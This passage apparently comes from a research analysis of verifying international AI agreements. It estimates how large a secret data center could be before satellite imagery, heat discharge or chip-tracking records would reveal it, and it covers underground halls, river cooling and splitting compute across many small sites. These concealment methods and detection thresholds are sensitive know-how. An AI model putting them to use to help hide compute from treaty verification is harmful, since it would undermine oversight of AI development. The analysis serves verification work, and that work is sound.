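Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the excavated rock may still be visible. A hall with Ajman's footprint and a 6 m ceiling would require removing about 600,000 m³ of rock, and heaps of excavated rock at Behjatabad were visible in images with 10 m resolution. Denser racks would need less space, and using an old mine would avoid most of the digging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction.

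The other problem is heat, which Wasil and colleagues suggest a violator could pump into a large body of water. Zhang and von Hippel's calculation for reactors applies here too, since a river warms by the same amount whatever the source of the heat. To stay below their detection limit of 0.2°C, a 100 MW data center would have to mix its heat into about 120 m³ of water per second. Concealed water cooling is therefore quite plausible at that size, but a 1,000 MW data center would need ten times as much water, which only a very large river or the sea could provide.

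#### Many small sites

A country could also divide its computing among several places and connect them. This doesn't automatically defeat a search, because more sites mean more chances for a mistake. If each of n sites has an independent probability q of being found, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If someone split 1,000 MW into 20 sites of 50 MW, analysts with only a 10% chance of finding each site would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With 200 sites of 5 MW and a 1% chance of finding each, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

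However, the formula is too favorable to the searchers. The sites would probably share a design, so whatever hid one would tend to hide the others. If the sites have no visible sign, q is close to zero and adding more sites barely raises the chance of finding one. Finding one 5 MW site would also reveal only 0.5% of the total, although an inspection there might turn up records of the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programs and the tracking of chips from the factory onward could work even when computing is split among small sites.

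### How large a site could stay hidden

The argument that large data centers are hard to hide is strongest for the biggest projects. Meta's planned Hyperion site, at about 1,000 MW, is expected to cover almost as much land as Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Builders also have to bring in power lines or turbines, cooling equipment and thousands of workers, all of which leave evidence beyond satellite images.

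Chip records provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100 chips would draw roughly 1,000 MW, so these records limit how many very large secret sites there could be, but can't alone rule out one. The records also identify the chips' owners, not their locations, so images would still be necessary.

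Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. If someone does, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10 MW figure depends on Clymer's classifier and applies to recognizing a data center that an analyst is already looking at. A practical limit near 100 MW seems more realistic for searching a whole country, since Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, warns that many smaller sites could go unreported even in the United States, where nobody is trying to evade a treaty.

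| Power | What is visible from above | Could it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | Square kilometers of cleared land, several large buildings, substations or turbines | Very unlikely above ground; difficult anywhere |
| 100 MW | A very large building with extensive cooling equipment | Unlikely for an ordinary design; possible in an existing factory or underground |
| 10 MW | Often a group of cooling towers beside a modest building | Likely in a country-wide search, though an analyst could recognize it once directed there |
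| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Almost certainly |
| 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost certainly |

The last column is a judgment based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured recall in a search for deliberately hidden data centers. An ordinary construction detector and a few sharp images should be enough to find sites of several hundred megawatts or more. Satellite searches are unlikely to find sites below about 10 MW. Between those sizes, detection depends mainly on how hard the builder tries to hide the site.

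Newer chips will make a given computing limit harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but Epoch AI projects about 5,000 per megawatt of IT power for the Google building due to open in Omaha in July 2028. With such chips, a data center could reach the proposed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second with about 10 MW instead of 50 MW, and a country-wide search would probably fail to find one that small.
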